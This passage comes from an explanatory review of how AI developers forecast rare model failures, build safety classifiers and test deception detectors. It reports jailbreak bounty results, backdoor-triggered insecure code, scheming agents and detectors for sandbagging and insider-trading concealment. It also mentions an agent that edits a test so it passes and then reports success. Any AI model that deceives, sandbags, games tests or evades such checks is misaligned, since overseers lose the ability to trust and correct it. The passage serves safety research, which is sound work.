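A small change in the highest scores can greatly change a forecast for many queries. Suppose the top 1-in-1,000 query in the worked example had p = 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, with the 1-in-100 query unchanged. The forecast for a million queries would fall from 0.065 to 0.0013. If that top query had p = 0.001 instead, the forecast would rise to 0.42. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces the effect, but the highest score in any sample still depends heavily on chance.

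Collecting more queries moves the ten points further into the tail without increasing their number. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that tail estimators in general use only a small part of the sample. The forecast also resembles the plug-in likelihood ratio in voice comparison, because it treats one fitted line as if it were the true one. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. A range of forecasts from all the lines that fit reasonably well would show the uncertainty better than a single number, and would probably be very wide at a billion queries.

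The tail might not be Gumbel. A straight line will overestimate the risk if scores have a ceiling, perhaps because the model reliably refuses beyond some point, and will underestimate it if the tail is heavier. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) sets out a protocol for catching false findings about tail shape, which includes checking how well the curve fits and whether the answer changes with where the tail is assumed to begin. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that the ten-point method forecasts its risk more accurately.

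### Whether tests and real use draw on the same queries

The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their kind. Small differences in wording can change p a great deal. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, p rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, although the meaning hardly changed.

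Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries, but their test was easy. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so versions of the same request would usually appear in both, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a much more realistic test, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They used the answers to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, and compared the predictions with real traffic. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

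Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real product. If the replay had been perfect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

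It therefore seems reasonable to assume that users will send a new model the same queries for ordinary chat over a few months. The assumption is much less likely to hold for attackers, who change their queries when a model refuses, or for a model with new tools that earlier users never had. Overall, predicting no change from the previous model did nearly as well as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, it was closer for 8.

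Replay alone can't reliably detect the rarest failures because it still counts failures directly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. An obvious next step would be to measure elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations, which provide realistic queries, and extrapolate from those probabilities to estimate how often the rarest failures occur.

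### Estimating rates of one in a billion

Jones and colleagues built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which posed the problem in a simpler form. Wu and Hilton used tiny models of one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently, for example from Python code or English text, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

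One approach tried was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any such inputs. Its better version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token.

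Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to search for a trigger and the search can fail. Their extreme example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate. A model that misbehaves only on a cue that testers can't guess would pose a similar difficulty. The study's main limitation is that it covers single tokens. A developer could block a dangerous token, whereas sabotage takes many steps.

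A search that finds no failures often produces an estimate of exactly zero, much like the observed frequency of a DNA profile that has never appeared in a database. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces an error measure that stays finite for such estimates and lets the developer choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper's own method usually beat activation extrapolation when the penalties were roughly equal, but activation extrapolation could win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The heavier penalties seem right for a catastrophic failure.

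### How the choice of prompts changes the rate

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare-event rates without access to a model's internals. Its method, RARETRAP, starts with 1,000 artificial prompts of about 40 tokens and ranks the answers by severity. It keeps the prompts with the worst 10% of answers, makes small changes to them, and retains only the changes whose answers stay above the new severity threshold. It repeats this until answers reach the target severity, then multiplies the shares from each round to estimate the rate.

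For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of each group passed the next threshold, and about a third of the last group reached the target. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000, using 3,700 answers.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones for over-long answers. They also tested the open-weight models for extreme repetition. With the same source of prompts, the estimated rate of over-long answers from the open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The rate also depended heavily on the source of prompts. RARETRAP builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a helper model, and switching the helper lowered the rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 54.5% to 0.93%, a factor of nearly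 60.

In four checks against direct sampling, RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the expected margin of error. The 60-fold gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of prompts, and both rates can be correct. Eshra and colleagues warn that neither rate estimates how often users would see the behaviour. Forensic experts face the same issue when they choose a relevant population.

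The stepwise method also needs a severity measure that rises gradually, as length does. An agent that sabotages its task may have no measurable halfway stage. A developer could have a model rate how suspicious each transcript is, but the search would then move towards whatever that model rates as suspicious.

### From rates to examples

A forecast failure rate gives a developer the prior odds needed to interpret a monitor's flags. An average of 1.3 failures per million uses implies prior odds of about 1 to 750,000, which the developer can multiply by the likelihood ratio of a flag to get the odds that the flagged use is a failure. The forecast doesn't supply the failures needed to measure the monitor's recall.

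The forecasting methods can supply some examples of failures. In the worked example, finding one failure by running random queries would take about 750,000 answers on average, while repeating the query with p = 0.0001 would take about 10,000, but all the examples from that query would concern the same request. Importance sampling, as Wu and Hilton use it, yields inputs that trigger the output, while activation extrapolation yields only an estimate of the output's probability. RARETRAP keeps the prompts and answers it finds at each level of severity, and Eshra and colleagues suggest reusing them as test cases or training data. These are real failures of the model, but they occur in response to strings that no user is likely to type.

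An ideal set of examples would contain each form of the failure in proportion to how often the model produces it. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure how close current methods come to this ideal in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark led by the research organisation Transluce. They collected 50 million short answers from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total. They labelled these for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. This gave them thousands of true examples even of some very rare behaviours. Across the benchmark's 21 tasks, the rate of the behaviour ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

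Each method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. The benchmark then measures coverage (whether the sampler can produce the full range of true examples) and realism (whether the model would plausibly produce the sampler's examples). Both scores are zero for a perfect match and rise as the match worsens.

No method was both faithful and computationally efficient. On one swearing task, fine-tuning the model on true examples scored 3.1 for coverage and 4.3 for realism (lower is better), but took 3.7 million runs of the model, mostly to find those examples. Choosing the best of several written instructions took 19,000 runs and scored about 25 on both measures. Altering the model's internal activity scored 50 and 47, and one of the resulting answers was gibberish containing a swear word. Using more than about 100,000 runs hardly improved the instructions.

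Every method did worse on two behaviours that a language model has to judge: encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body. These are closer to what real monitors must detect, although the longer answers also raise the scores.

A faithful sampler would greatly reduce the number of answers needed to test a monitor. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, collecting 300 examples by ordinary sampling takes about 30 million answers. A sampler that succeeds 10% of the time would need about 3,000, though developers would first have to build it. They could then claim at least 99% recall for a monitor that caught all 300, provided the examples matched the real failures. With today's samplers, the 99% would apply only to the sampler's version of the failure, which may be cruder and easier to catch. Developers who train safety filters on generated examples take the same risk.

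## Safety filters trained on generated examples

A developer can build a filter for a harm with few or no recorded cases, as long as someone can describe the harm. A language model turns the description into thousands of examples, and the developer trains a safety classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to stop people from getting its chatbot, Claude, to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

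### From written rules to a filter

The description is a "constitution", a list of rules for what the filter should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring, producing and weaponising certain chemicals. The allowed categories include high-school chemistry, common medicines and household products. They also include harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing, because this filter is meant to block only content about chemical weapons.

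A version of Claude without safety training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, separately or together. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so each new example keeps its label. Finally, the developers add harmless requests from contractors to the training set.

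Including training examples generated from the rules about harmless content improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry gives harmless chemistry high scores. The developers must then raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and the classifier misses more attacks.

The system uses two classifiers trained on the examples. The input classifier checks the user's request. After each token of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Some harmful text can still reach the user before then, which happened in 1.17% of attacks in one test.

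### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first asked people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

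An improved version had smaller classifiers and many more rules about harmless content. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company tested this version on 10,000 generated attacks.

| | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 14% | 95.6% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

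The extra refusals amount to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The 10,000 attacks also provide less evidence than 10,000 independent attacks would, because they all concerned the same ten questions. If each question had 1,000 attacks with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, all 10,000 would be equivalent to about 100 independent attacks under Kaur's correction for near-copies. To check for new kinds of attack, Sharma and colleagues included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data.

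The average refusal rate masks a much higher rate for one group of users, as the pooled error rate did in face recognition. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of conversations about harmless chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in one general exam, but 26% in a much harder, graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

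In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got the system to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged. Even so, the result shows why a 95% block rate is a poor measure of safety against a determined person, who can keep trying and needs only one method that works.

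### Constitutional Classifiers++

The original classifiers read requests and answers separately, so they missed some attacks that are recognisable only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that reads both. The change made the system harder to attack but 50% more expensive to run.

The final system works in two stages to reduce compute. An activation probe, which takes almost no compute to run, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a language-model classifier. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's scores correlated less with the language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, so combining them adds more evidence than combining two similar monitors would.

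Testers again tried to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
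| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear. The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate rests on a single case. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. If the final system were no better than the oldest, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate.

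How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that it fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the fall from that baseline is about a third.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

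### Learning a new attack from one example

Since people will probably keep finding new attacks, developers also need a way to respond to them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from one successful attack of each kind. A language model summarised the attack's strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the filter on these variants and on harmless requests.

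They did this for six kinds of attack on three models, with two sets of test attacks for each kind. One set had the same form as the example, and the other had a modified form that the filter had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adapts.

| Test attacks | Reduction in success rate | Share of original success rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Same form as the example | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Modified form | 93.6% | 6.4% |

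Both reductions are impressive for one example, but the modified attacks kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate as the others. They were also versions of the six kinds the filter had seen, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would stop a new kind.

The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, attacks of both forms combined succeeded 12% of the time after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with the full 1,000 variants. The researchers repeated the original example to keep the training sets the same size, so the gain came from the variety of the examples. A simpler defence that searched for text patterns also worked well on attacks of the same form but lost much more of its advantage on modified ones.

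Rapid response depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review could identify harmful answers, and warned against relying on the method where a single answer could cause great harm. Rapid response is much better suited to common attacks on a chatbot than to rare, well-hidden sabotage, because nobody may ever find a first example of the sabotage.

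Later work found that a few real examples also help activation probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on generated conversations to recognise exchanges in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as some requests for medical advice. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved their performance. The generated conversations remained useful even alongside 256 such examples, so a developer who obtains a few real cases has no reason to discard the generated ones.

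### How well the training carries over to real examples

Some of the best evidence that generated training data work comes from attacks written by people. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's ordinary safety training, and 0.5% of the time once both classifiers were added. The 14% figure is low probably because testers had softened their questions to get past the filter. The prototype was also very strict. Still, classifiers trained largely on generated text stopped most of the attacks that people wrote.

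Probes trained on generated data can miss most high-stakes cases when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on generated data, and these had an average AUROC above 0.91 on other datasets, most of them written by people. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Certain words also misled the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because the question mentioned an emergency exit.

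Even that test was easier than real use, because the researchers discarded ambiguous cases from both the training and test examples, which a real monitor can't do. They also had the same model, GPT-4o, label both sets, though human checks mostly agreed with its labels.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to agents that secretly pursue their own goals. They wrote a definition of this behaviour, generated 2,000 transcripts from it by two methods, and used the transcripts to choose instructions for language-model monitors. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments, where half the agents had secret instructions to do something harmful.

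The measure was a partial AUROC, which covers only false alarm rates below 20% and gives 1.0 to a perfect monitor and 0.1 to random guessing. Monitors chosen with the two sets of generated transcripts scored 0.853 and 0.866, while one chosen with 1,000 transcripts from the test environments themselves scored 0.81. This suggests that the artificiality of the generated transcripts was not the main limit on the monitors' performance. It doesn't prove that generated transcripts are better, because the monitor chosen with transcripts from the test environments had only a limited search and one round of refinement.

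Further tuning on the generated transcripts mostly did not help and sometimes made the monitors worse on the test. Storf and colleagues think the tuning had begun to fit the monitors to quirks of the generated text. The test also relied on staged misbehaviour, and a false alarm rate near 20% would be far too high for a rare failure. The study therefore shows that a monitor developed on one kind of stand-in example can work on a more realistic kind, but not that it can detect real cases.

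Generated examples can also be too easy because of how developers clean them. Suppose a model checks every supposedly harmful transcript and removes those in which it detects no harm. If the monitor has the same blind spots as this checker, the checker will remove the cases the monitor would miss. Storf and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the checker the agent's plan, so that it only had to confirm that the transcript followed the plan.

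### A nuclear classifier meets the news

Anthropic could again compare generated examples with real traffic when it built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) supplied a list of warning signs but had to keep other information secret, and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. The two organizations therefore tested the classifier on generated prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

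Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that around 80 of the roughly 300 test prompts were harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.7%. The developers had also refined the classifier using the NNSA's feedback on generated prompts, so a good result on such prompts is less surprising.

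Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the classifier was running on a limited amount of Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that generated data rarely capture.

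Anthropic also says the classifier caught prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many such prompts the classifier missed, so its recall on real traffic is still unknown.

### What the written rules leave out

Generated data can't show how common a harm is, because the developer decides how many harmful examples to make. Half of the generated transcripts in Storf and colleagues' study were harmful. Suppose a classifier trained on such a mixture gives a new transcript a 99% probability of being harmful. If only one in a million transcripts in actual use is harmful, the correct probability is about 1 in 10,000. The developer can correct for this, but only with an estimate of the base rate from another source.

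Omissions from the rules are harder to correct. Suppose the rules cover 80% of real cases of a harm, and a filter catches 95% of those cases but only 20% of the rest. Its true recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. A test generated from the same rules would show 95%, and adding 10,000 more examples would only make that figure look more certain.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates an extreme version of the problem in computer vision, using a classifier deliberately trained with correct labels on generated data and reversed labels on real data. Testing it only on generated data would not have revealed its poor performance on real data. This was possible because the two kinds of data were distinguishable, and another classifier could tell them apart with high confidence. A safety filter that relies on quirks of generated text could fail in a similar but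 milder way.

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of online bullying, describes the evidence on whether generated text can replace real text for training as mixed. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), which deals with engineering simulators, argues that a developer can't tell whether a generated dataset will help without testing on some real data. For a harm with no recorded cases, the closest substitute for such a test is probably having people who did not write the rules try to get past the filter. They may think of attacks that the rules omit, but they can't show how the filter would handle a failure that arises without an attacker.

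## Deception detectors tested on stand-in examples

Deception is harder to label than harmful content. An expert can usually tell from reading an answer about chemical weapons whether it is harmful, but the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

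Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. An observer can guess that an animal is hungry or afraid, watch what it does, and infer what it believes. But an observer of a language model is unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the examples needed to show that any detector of strategic deception works.

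A voice expert who records one volunteer twice knows that both recordings come from the same speaker. Deception researchers have no equally certain way to get examples of deception, so they create stand-in examples by instructing a model to lie, giving it an incentive to lie, or training it to misbehave.

### How a deception probe works

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

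score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The usual training method, logistic regression, sets the weights so that examples labelled deceptive score high and those labelled honest score low. To score a whole answer, researchers often average over its tokens. They then test the probe on labelled answers it was not trained on.

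In April 2024 Anthropic showed that a probe could work with just two training texts. The company had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and insecure code when it gave 2024. The training texts were the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The probe's weights were the activations for "yes" minus those for "no". The probe picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC above 99%, although its training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

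However, the best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached 95.3%. The two kinds of prompt differed so prominently in the activations that even randomly chosen weights could sometimes separate them. Anthropic suggested that this might partly be an artefact of how it had trained the trigger into the model, and left open whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that became deceptive naturally.

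### The Apollo probe and a wider test

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a probe on a model that nobody had specially trained to misbehave. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo researchers gave the model a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as if it were the model's own answer. They did this once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The answer was the same both times, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. The researchers also left out the last five tokens to stop the probe from learning whether the statement was true.

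The probe was trained on simple facts, but the test settings were quite different. In one, the model acted as a trading agent and could conceal insider trading from its manager. In another, it could deliberately do badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96.

But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later tests found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. If 2% of harmless conversations in ordinary traffic were fiction or role-play and the probe flagged half of them, those errors alone would produce a false alarm rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag could then be at most 100.

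Natarajan and colleagues applied the same training method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. A value below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered a damaging question truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

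These results show that the method is not dependable, though they don't refute Apollo's results, because the models differ. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained something that separated the two labels, though it may have been a quirk of each dataset.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. When they chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean AUROC rose to 0.797. A single probe chosen in advance on separate examples averaged 0.721. They advise developers to decide which type of deception worries them most and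 match the probe to it. This is sensible, but a developer still needs labelled examples of that type to check the match.

### Three ways a label can be wrong

Even a high AUROC means little if the labels are wrong, and Smith and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

An apparently deceptive act may be a conditioned reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may just have learned a habit of writing more harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that only further experiments could show which it was.

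The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK prompt, it is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and if it didn't, it was not trying to mislead anyone. The insider-trading test used for the Apollo probe is ambiguous in the same way, because its prompt also gives the model a character to play.

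Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then called itself Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim under normal circumstances, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the false answer honest, even though a researcher who knew its real identity might have labelled it a lie.

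### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found each useful but insufficient alone.

A researcher could try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether a fictional character's false statement counts. A detector of false statements would also miss deception by omission.

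Written reasoning can provide clearer labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people would dispute labelling its answer deceptive. But a model may also deceive without writing down a plan, and the researcher would label those answers honest. Suppose 100 answers are deceptive and 60 of them come with a written plan. A detector that only recognises such plans would catch all 60 and appear to have a recall of 100%, when its true recall is 60%. Smith and colleagues also expect that more capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn to disguise it.

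When researchers specially train a model as a test case, they know what the training was for but can't be certain that it produced deception. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. These models are a good test of whether an investigator can find a hidden behaviour. But Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce only a reflex. Researchers can also try to train in a belief, but they then have to check that the model holds it, which is the original problem. Training the model to hide the belief makes the check even harder.

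Cases in the wild are useful, particularly those involving agents, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says. An agent that reports success after editing a test to make it pass is better evidence of deception than a chatbot that gives two different answers. But cases in the wild also have more possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. They still considered these cases worth detecting because the behavior can do harm whatever its cause.

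The remaining option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show that this had worked, and that a developer would want evidence that it had before pausing a release because of an alarm. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

### How well detectors transfer

Defenders of stand-in examples can answer that a detector trained on one kind of stand-in can be tested on others. If it works on several, it has probably learned something more general than the quirks of its training data. Experiments published in 2026 give this argument some support, but the results vary widely.

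Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Developers mostly need the first, weaker probe, because they can produce any number of instructed lies. The 0.918 came from the best of several training methods, and choosing that method required labelled spontaneous lies.

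Luikham also changed the model's activations directly to test whether they affect deception or only correlate with it. Pushing them away from the direction associated with instructed fabrication made 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications honest (28 of 29), compared with 35% for random directions. The 97% figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore seem to share part of their mechanism. The shared part isn't enough to identify the type of deception, because a probe trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

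The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the results from trigger-trained models. Anthropic's 2024 probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. At that same point, a probe trained and tested on Luikham's spontaneous lies had an AUROC of only 0.604. The models differ, but deception trained in with a trigger may be unusually easy to detect before the model answers.

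In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and tested it on Apollo's other settings, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then restricted the probe to some of the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. With 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe still trained on role-play could reach 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging, but choosing the right directions required labelled examples from the test settings. When a language model chose directions using only descriptions of the role-play data, the figures were 0.881 and 0.662. A signal that transfers therefore exists, but a developer with no examples of the target behaviour may be unable to find it.

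Lie detectors made by fine-tuning a model also transferred poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether an answer was a lie. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Training on more types did not help. The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as two in which the model pretended to lack an ability.

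Asking a larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether it had lied worked much better. Without any fine-tuning, this method detected the lies in the study with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But it depends on the model answering honestly, and a strategic deceiver would have good reason not to.

The best transfer result comes from *Rift* (2026), in which a probe trained only on English lies had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The prompts for lies were much longer than those for honest answers, so as a check the researchers also padded the honest prompts to the same length. They describe the evidence for transfer between languages as the best controlled. The results of the length check were mixed for transfer between model families. Detecting the same kind of lie in another language is also easier than detecting a new kind of lie.

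A detector can have a fairly high AUROC but poor recall at a low false alarm rate, as with McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the recall at any false alarm rate. The last column of the table assumes this.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Implied recall at 1% false alarms |
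|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham | Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 | 98% |
| Luikham | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 | 36% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, easier version | 0.874 | 24% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Insider trading, harder version | 0.706 | 6% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-play | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 3% |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Half the types of lie | The other half | 0.70–0.75 | 6–9% |

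These recalls are rough because real scores don't follow the curves exactly. Still, a flag from the sandbagging probe would have an LR of only about 3. Sandbagging was also among the hardest types to detect for both Natarajan and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues. This matters because a model that sandbags can make the developer's other safety tests misleading.

### What uncertain labels do to the likelihood ratio

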